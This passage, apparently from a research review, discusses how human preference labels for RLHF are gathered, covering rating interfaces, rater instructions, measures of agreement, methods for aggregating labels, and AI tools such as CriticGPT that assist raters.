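Scores depend partly on how strict the rater is. If a strict rater gives a good answer 5 and a lenient rater gives a worse one 6, pooling the scores ranks the worse answer higher. When one person compares both answers, that person's strictness cancels out. But if both answers are dangerous, the comparison still produces a winner and doesn't record that both were unacceptable. InstructGPT's raters therefore used two screens, which *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes. On one they scored an answer from 1 to 7 and recorded other facts about it, and on the other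 they ranked all the answers to a prompt.

When raters mark passages in an answer, a developer can see what was wrong with it. A single score can be equally low for a factual error in the third sentence and for a rude tone, though the two need different remedies. Marking takes closer reading than scoring, and two raters who agree about a fault may still highlight different words.

"Cannot tell" and "equally good" are different judgements, and a developer should record them separately. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) reports that people in an early experiment on learning from preferences could press one key for a tie and another for "can't tell". Training usually treats a tie as half a win for each answer, which pulls their scores together. This makes sense if the rater judged the answers equal. But if the rater could not check two programs and only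 one of them works, counting the response as a tie trains the reward model to rate working and broken programs equally. Without either option, the rater has to choose an answer and may go by length or tone.

Survey researchers have long disagreed about "don't know" options, because people can use them to avoid thinking. Eckman and colleagues report that when Beck's group offered the option to half of their annotators, fewer than 3% chose it and the distribution of labels did not change. In another study, annotators marked themselves uncertain more often on some genres of text, and the trained model performed worse on the same genres. These results suggest the option does little harm and can identify difficult material. But they come from short classification tasks, and raters might need the option much more often for long technical answers.

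### Ranking four to nine answers at once

For InstructGPT, raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Ranking K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so the number rises from six with four answers to 36 with nine. Comparing those 36 pairs separately would mean reading 72 answers instead of nine.

Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons, but they are not independent. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking can carry at most about 18.5 bits of information, roughly half of what 36 separate choices could. A rater who accidentally drags the best answer to the bottom reverses eight comparisons at once, and one who misreads the prompt may make all 36 unreliable.

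This overlap also caused a problem in training. Each of the nine answers appears in eight comparisons, so if engineers shuffle all the comparisons into one dataset, training updates the reward model on the same answer up to eight times in a single pass through the data. The model can then overfit, meaning that it memorises particular answers instead of learning what raters value in them.

The researchers therefore kept all the comparisons from one prompt together as a single element of the batch, the group of examples behind each adjustment of the network. Shi explains that this reduced the overfitting caused by the correlation between comparisons. The reward model scores each of the nine answers once, and the software calculates all 36 gaps between those scores and uses them in the same adjustment. This also saves computing time, since 36 separate pairs would require 72 scorings. If the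 software averages the loss over the comparisons within each element, a prompt with nine answers counts as much as one with four, instead of six times as much.

Batching does not correct the rater's mistakes, so a misread prompt still produces 36 misleading comparisons. The number of comparisons also overstates how much human judgement a dataset contains. The roughly 33,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for the reward model would yield about 200,000 comparisons with four answers each and nearly 1.2 million with nine, but only about 33,000 rankings either way. To guard against misreadings, a developer needs a second person to rank the answers to some of the prompts.

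### A standard to apply or an opinion to report

The instructions may matter more than the layout. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish between prescriptive and descriptive instructions. Raters given prescriptive instructions are asked to apply a standard that someone else has written, such as a company's content policy, while those given descriptive instructions are asked for their own view.

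To show the difference, the researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The tweets came from the collection that Kern and colleagues later used. The descriptive group said whether they personally felt a tweet was hateful. The prescriptive group received detailed guidelines and said whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. A control group received the prescriptive question with only a short definition.

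| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The kappa here implies that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement, compared with the observed 73.9%. Annotators in the control group agreed with each other no more than those in the descriptive group did, and disagreement within both groups tended to occur on the same posts. People therefore seem to apply their own views even when given a formal question with a short definition.

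High agreement doesn't show that the guidelines are right, just as it doesn't show that a rubric's criteria are good. But the guidelines make the rule visible, so others can criticise and revise it. Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement under prescriptive instructions as a sign that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work. Under descriptive instructions, disagreement may be what the researchers wanted to measure. They consider neither approach better in general, but warn that a dataset whose creators never chose between them represents neither a range of opinions nor a consistent policy.

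The result is also relevant to the five-layout experiment, in which Kern and colleagues gave annotators short definitions and a few examples. Those instructions were closer to the control condition than to detailed guidelines. Opinion questions are especially sensitive to wording and order, so detailed guidelines might have made the layout matter less, but neither study tested detailed guidelines with different layouts.

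Preference labelling often mixes the two approaches. A rater who is given pages of guidance and then asked which answer is "better" can reasonably wonder whether to apply the developer's policy or give their own opinion.

### Getting people to answer as the training assumes

A preference algorithm also relies on an assumption about how people turn their values into choices. Developers usually try to make that assumption match how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried changing the task so that people's choices would fit the assumption.

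Their participants compared short clips of a vehicle driving around a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. If the vehicle makes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins, the clip scores −1. If it makes three moves towards the destination and collects none, the clip scores −3. But the first vehicle is now six moves further from the destination than the second, so it will finish four points behind.

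The most common preference model, called partial return, assumes people add up the points within each clip. With the logistic formula used for reward models, it predicts 88% of choices will favour the coin collector. The regret model assumes people judge how far the driving fell short of the best possible route, and predicts only 2%. If people judge the driving but the algorithm assumes they count points, the algorithm may wrongly infer that coins are bad.

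The researchers taught everyone the scoring rules and then tried three ways of influencing the choices:

- Showing: the screen displayed each clip's partial return or its regret, without telling people to use the figure. There were 39 to 43 people in each condition. Both figures moved choices towards the matching model (p < 0.01).
- Training: people learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised with feedback. There were 10 people in each condition, and both kinds of training had a clear effect (p < 0.01).
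- Rewording: the screen asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making", instead of which path people preferred. With nine people in each condition, only the question about immediate outcomes had a statistically significant effect, and it was small (p < 0.05).

Developers can't show people the figures in real feedback work, because that requires knowing the values they want to learn. Training is more practical but doesn't always transfer. When people trained on the delivery game then judged a spaceship game with different rules, training in partial return still influenced them but training in regret did not. People in the regret condition reported more difficulty focusing, and the researchers suspect that the calculation tired them. Their choices may also have had less room to change, since people already tended to judge by regret without training.

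Labels closer to the assumed model did not always lead to better results. In the original game, the labels from people trained in partial return fitted that model closely, but the algorithm learned poor reward functions from them. The researchers attribute this to the true point values being hard to recover from partial returns in this game.

Rewording the question takes the least effort, but its effects were the least predictable. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked 10 people which path they would "prefer to start with", so that they would consider both the points in a clip and the prospects at its end. The wording did not significantly increase choices based on that combination, but it moved people towards the regret model, which the researchers had not intended. The statistical tests compared individual labels, and labels from the same person tend to resemble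 one another, so results from nine or ten people per group are less certain than the p-values suggest.

These results apply most directly to AI agents that take many steps. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that the preference models make largely the same predictions when a rater compares two single chatbot replies.

### Does steering distort what raters value?

Training raters to suit an algorithm could produce consistent labels that no longer express what the raters care about. A rater who has learned to judge immediate outcomes might prefer an agent that finishes a task quickly by deleting a file the user will need tomorrow. The label would fit the algorithm's assumption, but the agent would learn to delete files that users still need.

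Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change how people express their values, not the values themselves. Their experiments cannot show whether this holds outside the game, because the researchers assigned the values as points, so participants had no personal stake in the coins for the training to distort. Knowing the points also let the researchers check whether the algorithm had recovered the right values, which is harder to do with people's real opinions about chatbot answers.

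No question is neutral, either. "Which do you prefer?" leaves raters to choose between judging immediate results and judging the quality of decisions, and the developer doesn't find out which they chose. A more specific question at least makes that choice explicit. It is easiest to defend under prescriptive instructions, where raters are supposed to apply the developer's standard. If the developer wants raters' own views, it should check whether a model trained on labels from the specific question predicts what the same people choose when they have more time and a plainer question.

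Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest reducing the risk by collecting separate sets of answers to different questions. For example, winning a lottery is better than losing it, but buying the ticket may still be a bad decision. A developer learns more by asking raters about both the outcome and the decision than by training them to report only one.

### Splitting answers into claims

Shi, Cheng and colleagues changed how the answers are presented instead of changing the question. Their interface, DxHF, uses GPT-4 to split two answers into short claims that each contain one piece of information. It shows less relevant claims in lighter grey and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. The original text remains available. The idea comes from 1970s research on judgement, which found that people often judge more accurately when they break a hard question into parts.

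In the study, 160 people recruited through Prolific each compared five pairs of answers with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side screen. The order of the two screens varied between people. Accuracy was 61.6% with the ordinary screen and 66.3% with DxHF (p = 0.029), but each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF. Among the 138 people who were not always completely certain of their choices, accuracy was 6.4 percentage points higher with DxHF.

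"Accuracy" here means agreement with a crowdworker's label in the same Anthropic dataset that SEAL examined, so a bias that the participants shared with that crowdworker would not show up in it. Shi, Cheng and colleagues found that the interface made people's answers less varied and closer to the consensus.

If the labels used to measure accuracy are correct and people's errors are independent, one judgment that is right 66.3% of the time carries about as much information as two that are right 61.6% of the time. The extra 18 seconds are then worthwhile whenever an ordinary comparison takes more than about 17 seconds. The true gain in accuracy could be much smaller or larger, because the whole study used only ten pairs of answers.

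The DxHF researchers left out short answers, pairs that differed by more than 30 words and questions that needed specialist knowledge. This kept a preference for longer answers from distorting the comparison, but the study therefore does not show whether DxHF helps with technical answers or reduces that preference.

A smaller study tested which features mattered by having 36 people make three comparisons with each version of the interface. They chose correctly in 72 of 108 comparisons (66.7%) with the full interface, 71 (65.7%) without the links and 68 (63.0%) without the shading for relevance. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. People rated the full interface as more useful, but several participants in the main study found the extra information distracting for simple questions.

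One participant also warned that the interface made it tempting to analyse parts of an answer without reading the whole answer. An answer can consist of true, relevant claims and still be condescending, badly organised or misleading in its emphasis. Shi, Cheng and colleagues accept that the design suits factual and practical comparisons better than judgements of tone, style or coherence. The software's choice of which claims to fade could also influence raters, a general risk of interfaces that show AI suggestions.

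### What nobody has compared yet

Shi's short 2026 workshop paper on interfaces compares six designs, three for simulated agents and three for language models. They range from two plain columns of text to a circular chart from which people select whole groups of behaviours to compare. In all six, the software turns the rater's input into choices between pairs. A more elaborate screen may help someone judge better, but the reward model still receives only the winner and loser of each pair.

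Shi proposes interfaces that would also accept ratings, corrections, demonstrations and written descriptions, or show a model's intermediate reasoning. The paper compares how the six interfaces work but does not measure their accuracy or evaluate the resulting models, so it provides no evidence for choosing among them.

The experiments on individual designs also leave gaps. Kern and colleagues did not reverse the order of the two buttons on their single screen, and later said they should have. None of these experiments followed a change in a preference screen through to a finished chatbot. Kern and colleagues measured how the layout affected trained models, but those were small classifiers of tweets. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained reward functions for simple games, and the DxHF study stopped after collecting labels.

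Such a trial would randomly assign raters to one of two screens, show both groups the same prompts and answers, and train one model on each group's labels. People who had used neither screen could then judge the two models. Researchers could also score both models on tests with known answers, in case the judges shared the raters' biases.

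## When raters disagree, is anyone wrong?

Two raters can use the same well-designed screen and still choose different answers. In one example from MultiPref, a public set of preference labels, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer lists things to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that the choice depends on the person's taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the raters' disagreement to how much detail people like, in which case nobody made a mistake. If the question had been about the dose of a medicine, raters who chose an answer with the wrong dose would have been mistaken.

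### Four sources of disagreement

Raters may disagree because of slips, lack of expertise, an ambiguous task or different values. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the causes more broadly into data, task and annotator factors, and notes that they interact. For instance, different social groups may read an ambiguous sentence differently. The first list is more useful to a developer because each cause on it needs a different response.

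| Source | If the same rater sees the item again | Reasons the raters give | Most useful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The choice often changes | They don't fit the choice | Repeat the item |
| Missing expertise | The choice usually stays the same | They cite style or a false claim | Compare with experts |
| Ambiguous task | The choice may change with the reading | They rest on different readings | Rewrite the instructions |
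| Different values | The choice usually stays the same | They share the facts but weigh them differently | See whether the split survives the other tests |

The easiest test is to show raters some items twice, far enough apart that they forget their first answers. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), a small study with 15 annotators, repeated 10% of the examples after a week.

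If two raters agree on 73% of pairs, it could be because every pair has a better answer and each rater independently finds it 84% of the time. It could also be because all raters agree on 46% of the pairs and are evenly split by firm personal tastes on the rest. Showing raters the same pairs again can help distinguish these cases, since raters making random errors will repeat only about 73% of their choices, while raters following firm tastes will repeat nearly all of them.

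Having raters label the same items again cannot reveal missing expertise, because a rater who believes a false claim this week will probably believe it next week. Comparing their labels with those of experts can reveal it, provided it is clear who the experts are. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of tweets from vulnerable groups in Chicago, in which community members marked more posts as aggressive than student annotators did. The community members knew the setting better but also wanted to protect their neighbours. Using their labels as the expert standard would therefore build in that caution as well as their knowledge.

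Written reasons help separate the remaining cases. For Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required raters to justify each choice in one or two sentences. People sometimes make up a reason after choosing, so a justification may not show why a rater made the choice.

If clearer instructions remove the disagreement, the task was probably ambiguous. In the experiment on prescriptive and descriptive instructions, detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement. But strict rules can produce agreement on something nobody meant to measure. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts how researchers classified television programmes by violence. Their annotators agreed well, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

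Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia dataset. Raters preferred opposite answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs with only ties or slight preferences. The researchers examined samples of the pairs with opposite preferences, each of which could have several causes. Answer length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and an underspecified prompt was a cause in 20% and 22%. Errors in the answers, which raters may miss or weigh differently, were a cause in 14% and 24%.

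The researchers assigned these causes themselves and agreed only moderately on them. They also classed disagreements about length as differences of taste, although a rater who picks the longer answer to avoid checking it would look the same in the data as one who likes detail. Most of the disagreement probably isn't simple error, but poor checking may account for a larger share than these figures show.

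### Correcting agreement for chance

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance, as Fleiss' kappa did in the experiment on instructions, but applies to two raters instead of a larger group:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who each pick one of two answers at random agree 50% of the time. If two real raters agree on 73% of choices, their kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46, which means they achieved 46% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

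Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is much more common than the other. Kraus and Kroll compared two classifiers meant to keep controversial questions from a company's chatbot. Their labels matched on 87% of 7,795 questions. But one classifier flagged about 1% of the questions and the other 13%, so about 86% of the labels would have matched by chance. Kappa was only 0.09. Safety raters who see mostly harmless outputs can have a high agreement rate for the same reason, even if they rarely flag the same harmful ones.

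Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of raters, even when each has labelled only some of the items. It is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, report that researchers usually treat an alpha above 0.8 as strong and one near 0.6 as acceptable. A value around 0.33 or below may reflect a subjective task, poor guidelines or unqualified raters, and alpha alone is not enough to tell which.

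Published agreement figures also depend on which labels the researchers kept. Zhang and colleagues calculated a kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, for which they included labels that Nvidia had left out of its release. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, which has more than 40,000 pairs. All three use a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

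Nvidia collected three to five labels for each pair in HelpSteer3-Preference, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. This kind of selection can make even random labels appear to agree. If five people toss coins to choose between A and B, at least three always make the same choice, so keeping the three closest labels yields a kappa of 1. Nvidia's raters used a six-point scale and were not guessing, but the kappa of 0.89 measures the consistency of the filtered data, not how often the raters agreed before filtering.

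### Screening and expertise

InstructGPT is a useful historical reference for screening because Ouyang and colleagues published their criteria. They assessed candidates in four ways:

- Candidates flagged sensitive text, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
- Candidates ranked model outputs, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
- Candidates wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
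- Candidates said for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

The researchers made the final choice by judgement, using flexible cut-offs of 75% agreement on the first two tests and a score of 6 on the third. They used the fourth to cover a range of groups because they could not legally hire by demographic category.

The raters they hired agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The separate group that later checked the results came from the same suppliers but took no screening test, and its members agreed 77.3% of the time. In OpenAI's earlier summarisation project, researchers agreed about 73% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, the kappas are about 0.45, 0.55 and 0.46, though raters could also record ties, which changes the chance level.

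Raters screened for agreement with the researchers didn't agree with one another more than unscreened raters did. People chosen for their sensitivity to harm may notice more things to disagree about. The comparison can't establish this, because nobody assigned raters to the groups at random, but it does show that a high agreement rate is poor evidence of careful selection.

HelpSteer3-Preference selected for expertise more directly. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions, experience as software engineers for code, and fluency in the language for responses in other languages. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. They could search the internet but not use language models.

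Wang and colleagues partly credit this recruitment for the high kappa, but kappa was almost identical for science questions (0.894) and general ones (0.896). Agreement is also the wrong measure of expertise, because people who lack the same knowledge can agree on the same wrong answer. A better test would be to give specialists and generalists the same programming answers, then run the code to see which group more often chose programs that worked.

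### What more raters buy

If one answer really is better and raters judge independently, a majority is more reliable than an individual. When each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three raters is right 78% of the time, a vote of five 84% and a vote of eleven 92%. Going from one rater to five adds 14 percentage points, but going from five to eleven adds only 8.

Raters who share training, instructions or habits also tend to make errors on the same items. Suppose the errors of any two raters have a correlation of r. The variance of an average of n labels is then 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if the labels were independent, which gives

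effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between raters' errors is r = 0.1, the correction used in the example of strained raters shows that 100 raters are equivalent to about nine independent ones. Adding more raters of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r, which is ten here. If the 100 raters came from five separate groups of 20, with errors correlated only within each group, they would be equivalent to about 34 independent raters.

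Raters' judgements may depend partly on which labelling company hired them. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters hired through Scale AI usually called one answer "better", while those hired through a second company, Translated, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies trained raters differently, but Translated's raters also worked on different, possibly easier prompts.

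Inel and colleagues describe a way to choose the number of raters from pilot data. The developer repeatedly draws three raters per item at random, calculates alpha each time, then does the same with four, five and so on. The smallest number at which alpha barely varies is enough. But alpha can be stable even when everyone in the pool makes the same error, so they also recommend collecting the ratings again later and under different conditions.

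### Weighting raters by reliability and confidence

A simple majority gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the correct labels and the raters' reliability together:

1. For each item, take the share of raters who chose each label as a first estimate of the probability that the label is correct.
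2. Use these probabilities to estimate how common each label is and how often each rater makes each kind of error, such as marking a harmful answer as harmless.
3. Recalculate the probabilities for each item, giving more weight to raters with lower estimated error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose the method estimates that one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first chooses A and the other two choose B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are 9 × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6), or 4 to 1, even though most raters chose B. Because the method estimates each kind of error separately, it can also allow for a rater who flags harmless answers too readily.

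The method needs no known answers because it infers reliability from how well raters agree, but raters can agree for bad reasons. If three of five raters always choose the longer response and the other two read carefully, the method will treat the three as reliable and discount the careful pair whenever the two groups disagree. It also assumes that every item has one correct label, so a rater with unusual values looks inaccurate. Adding items with known answers helps with the first problem but not the second.

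One option that AISI proposes testing is to weight labels by confidence. A developer can give less weight either to choices a rater felt unsure about or to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. The weights in the example above are appropriate if raters who say they are 90% sure are right 90% of the time, but if those raters are right only 60% of the time, the weighting gives their mistakes too much influence.

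Some people also give the same confidence every time. In the DxHF study, 22 of the 160 participants were completely certain of every choice, so their confidence ratings could not be used to tell their good judgements from their bad ones. Developers should avoid using strength of preference as a substitute for confidence, because a rater can be sure that one answer is only slightly better.

AISI also proposes testing the effect of letting raters confer first. Discussion could correct a misreading, but it would make the raters' errors more correlated if one confident person persuaded the rest. Recording each rater's choice before and after the discussion would preserve the independent labels and show what the discussion changed.

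All of AISI's proposals for this problem assume that an output has a quality that someone could in theory know. If the answer about necklaces has no correct amount of detail, neither weighting nor discussion can find it.

### Should developers try to remove disagreement?

Munir and colleagues reviewed 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and argue that much of machine learning wrongly treats people as "noisy sensors" of a single truth, so that statistical models count cultural differences as random error. They also note that workers report platforms rejecting or penalising labels that depart from the expected answer, so workers learn to give the label the client wants. Workers then agree partly because they fear losing money, and a developer who sees only the labels may mistake this agreement for a shared opinion.

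This is a good reason not to dock raters' pay for disagreement alone. The review is weaker evidence about how much disagreement reflects culture or values. It synthesises themes from other papers and doesn't measure this proportion, and 291 of the 346 papers came from conferences on human-computer interaction, ethics and society, where critical studies of annotation are common. Some of the disagreement that the review argues for preserving will be accidental errors.

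Kraus and Kroll would decide task by task whether disagreement means somebody is wrong. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one correct result, so if raters disagree, at least one of them made an error. Classifying images follows definable rules but leaves some unclear cases. When raters identify sexist language, their answers depend on their backgrounds and beliefs. For tasks with a shared standard, Kraus and Kroll recommend clear instructions, practice rounds, short sessions and a pilot to find the causes of disagreement. For subjective tasks, they recommend recruiting people who resemble the eventual users and comparing the model with the whole distribution of their answers.

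Their case study shows how easily a developer can lose that distribution. To choose between their two classifiers, they asked 80 people about 50 questions that only the stricter one had flagged. Participants said whether each question called for a subjective or value-based response. Agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.21, but the researchers averaged the answers and chose the stricter classifier because most averages leaned towards yes. The participants had not said whether the chatbot should refuse such questions, and some may have wanted it to answer.

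The two papers disagree more about how many tasks are subjective than about how to handle those that are. For everyday chatbot answers, Zhang and colleagues' findings support Munir and colleagues, because most of the disagreements in Zhang's study involved style or unclear prompts. Code, arithmetic and medical doses have shared standards, so disagreement about them is a reason to check the answer.

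Training a reward model on every rater's label can still lose the disagreement. In theory, the model should score two answers equally when raters split evenly between them. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority labels and others on all the individual labels, and both kinds favoured one answer about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed. Models they trained to predict a range of rewards for each answer, instead of a single number, were better at identifying which pairs would divide people. A developer still has to decide what the chatbot should do in those cases, such as asking the user how much detail they want.

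### Whose judgement is the label?

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that developers cannot decide how to treat disagreement until they know what role raters play. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority to decide, as representatives of the wider population.

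| Role of raters | Whom to recruit | How to check their labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Compare with the designers' labels and with one another | Usually a single verdict, which designers may overrule |
| Supply evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Compare with one another | Usually a majority |
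| Supply evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Don't require agreement | Record the share holding each view |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample | Don't require agreement | Use a voting rule with its own moral justification |

Suppose 70 of 100 raters find a joke acceptable and 30 find it offensive, and most of the 30 belong to the group that the joke is about. If the raters' job is to apply the designers' judgement on their behalf, the designers can overrule the 70. If their job is to show what the community thinks, the finding is that 30% consider the joke offensive, and recording only "acceptable" loses it. If the raters have the authority to decide, a majority rule permits the joke, but a rule that protects minorities might not. Repeating items is useful in all three cases, because even raters with full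 authority can click the wrong button by mistake.

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because its researchers said they were "aligning to our preferences" and selected raters who agreed with them. But Coyne notes that the researchers also asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could identify, which treats candidates as a source of independent knowledge. In the final evaluation, the researchers told raters to settle borderline cases by asking themselves which output they would rather receive. A rater who did this reported a personal preference, but the researchers counted it as a measure of their own standard. Coyne suggests that such mixed signals may partly explain low agreement between raters, though nobody has tested this.

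The roles also affect who is responsible for the result. A company that selects raters for agreement with its staff and then presents their labels as the public's choice shifts responsibility to people who had no real power. Raters have authority only if the company commits in advance to following their decision even when it disagrees. A large and varied workforce doesn't necessarily represent the public either. The 6,400 raters of HelpSteer3-Preference came from many countries, but Nvidia sought many of them for their skills, so they were not a random sample of any population.

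Coyne recommends separating the qualities that developers now combine in one judgement and choosing the raters' role for each. Designers may reasonably set a chatbot's tone, and people with medical knowledge should check a dose. A representative sample can show what a community finds offensive. For politically controversial questions, such as whether a chatbot should state who won a disputed election or decline to answer, Coyne favours giving a representative group the authority to decide. Even if the facts are clear, whether the chatbot should decline is also a question of democratic legitimacy.

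Separate processes cost more to run, and the developer still has to combine their results. An answer may be both accurate and offensive, so its reward depends on how much weight each quality gets. Coyne treats the choice of these weights as another judgement, which designers could make themselves, base on evidence or hand to a representative group. Raters who are asked only "which is better?" also weigh these qualities, but each chooses their own weights and the developer never sees them.

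## Can AI systems help raters, or replace them?

A developer who separates accuracy, tone and offensiveness, as Coyne recommends, can also ask which of them an AI model could check. The model can help a rater in several ways:

- Pre-filled label: the screen opens with the model's answer already selected, and the rater keeps or changes it.
- Draft: the model writes a text for the rater to edit.
- Critique: the model lists the faults it finds in an answer, and the rater decides which are real.
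- Candidate answers: the model offers several answers with a reason for each, and the rater picks one.
- Subtasks: the model splits the question into smaller ones, answers those it is confident about and leaves the rest to the rater.

All of these can save work when the model is right. Whether they improve the labels depends largely on what raters do when the model is wrong, which overall accuracy doesn't measure.

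### Pre-filled labels, drafts and critiques

In *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)*, Wang, Stevens and colleagues (2024) tested pre-filled labels at Meta. They randomly split 46 professional annotators into two groups, which classified the same 1,187 comments on social media posts by relevance, civility and six other qualities. One group saw a small Llama model's confidence in each label, and labels with a confidence of 50% or more were already selected. This group took 12% less time per comment, or about three seconds. Accuracy, measured against the labels of more experienced auditors, was 96.5% with help and 96.3% without.

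The overall figure doesn't show changes in the rarer labels. Auditors agreed with 63% of annotators' "informative" labels without help, but only 40% with help. But annotators found more of the comments that auditors had marked as meaningful questions, 67% with help compared with 46% without. Each of these percentages is based on a few dozen comments at most.

Annotators also spent longer on comments where they disagreed with the model. Wang and colleagues read this as a sign that professionals check suggestions critically, but a difficult comment would cause both the delay and the disagreement. They did not report how often annotators kept a wrong suggestion.

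Giving annotators AI-written drafts was less successful. Two groups of ten annotators answered questions about 714 images. One group was given drafts from a version of Llama 3 and told not to copy them. Answers written with a draft were 39% longer and took 23% more time. In blind comparisons, auditors found the assisted answer more helpful in 26% of pairs and the unassisted one in 23%. But for the 40 questions that asked annotators to describe a scene, auditors found the unassisted answer more honest in 47% of pairs and the assisted one in 13%, because annotators had carried invented details from the drafts into their own answers. Meta used data from this task to fine-tune Llama 3, so these errors could have affected the finished model.

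*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder et al., 2025) studied how a model's suggestions affect the way people assign subjective labels. With suggestions, the 410 crowdworkers became more confident but no faster, and their labels moved far enough towards the suggestions to change the overall distribution. Language models also appeared to perform better when they were scored against the assisted labels. A developer who tests a model against labels that a similar model suggested is therefore partly measuring how often people accepted the suggestions.

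*Bias in the Loop*, a 2025 experiment by Beck and colleagues, looked at what makes people accept wrong AI suggestions. The researchers randomly assigned 2,784 participants to different versions of a task. Some only had to flag AI errors, while others also had to correct them. Those who had to correct errors were less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because finding an error gave them more work. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured it, but the researchers could not randomly assign attitudes, so some other difference between the groups may explain this result.

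A critique gives the rater something to verify. If a model claims that line 12 of a program fails on an empty list, the rater can try an empty list. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code. For errors that had arisen naturally in a model's code, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and it found more bugs than paid reviewers did. It also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent bugs than it did alone, but caught only about as many real ones. The models are now obsolete, but the question of what the person adds to the AI still matters.

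### How often people and AI make different mistakes

People add most where they are right and the AI is wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. (They are not the group that designed DxHF.) People and AI systems are complementary when they make mistakes on different items, so combining them could work better than using either alone.

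The researchers assembled 3,957 items from eight datasets and collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on Prolific. For some items, raters decided whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. For others, they answered factual questions or guessed which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people judged each item without help, three with candidate answers and three with subtasks. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the human answer. The AI answers came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, neither of which was its developer's most capable model.

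Without help, people were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. For every 1,000 items, the results divide as follows:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 498 | 127 |
| People wrong | 155 | 220 |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% of items that only people got right the "opportunity", because choosing the human answer there would correct an AI error, and the 15.5% that only the AI got right the "risk", because choosing the human answer there would introduce one. An ideal selector, which picks a correct answer whenever either source has one, would get 498 + 127 + 155 = 780 items right, or 78.0%.

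The selector's gain over the better source always equals the smaller of the two measures. Sonnet is the better source here and already gets the 155 right, so the selector adds only the 127. If people and Sonnet had been right on exactly the same items, both measures would have been zero and the selector would have added nothing.

People were right on 127 of the 347 items that Sonnet got wrong. If human and AI errors had been independent, people would have been right on 217 of them (62.5%). The errors overlap because some items are hard for everyone, but the two AI models' errors overlapped more. The correlation was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini and 0.41 between people and a model, where 1 means that two sources are right and wrong on exactly the same items. On the items reserved for testing, always choosing the correct answer when either source gave it would reach 78–79% accuracy with people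 and one model, but only 75% with the two models. People were less accurate than Gemini overall, but on seven of the eight datasets they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did.

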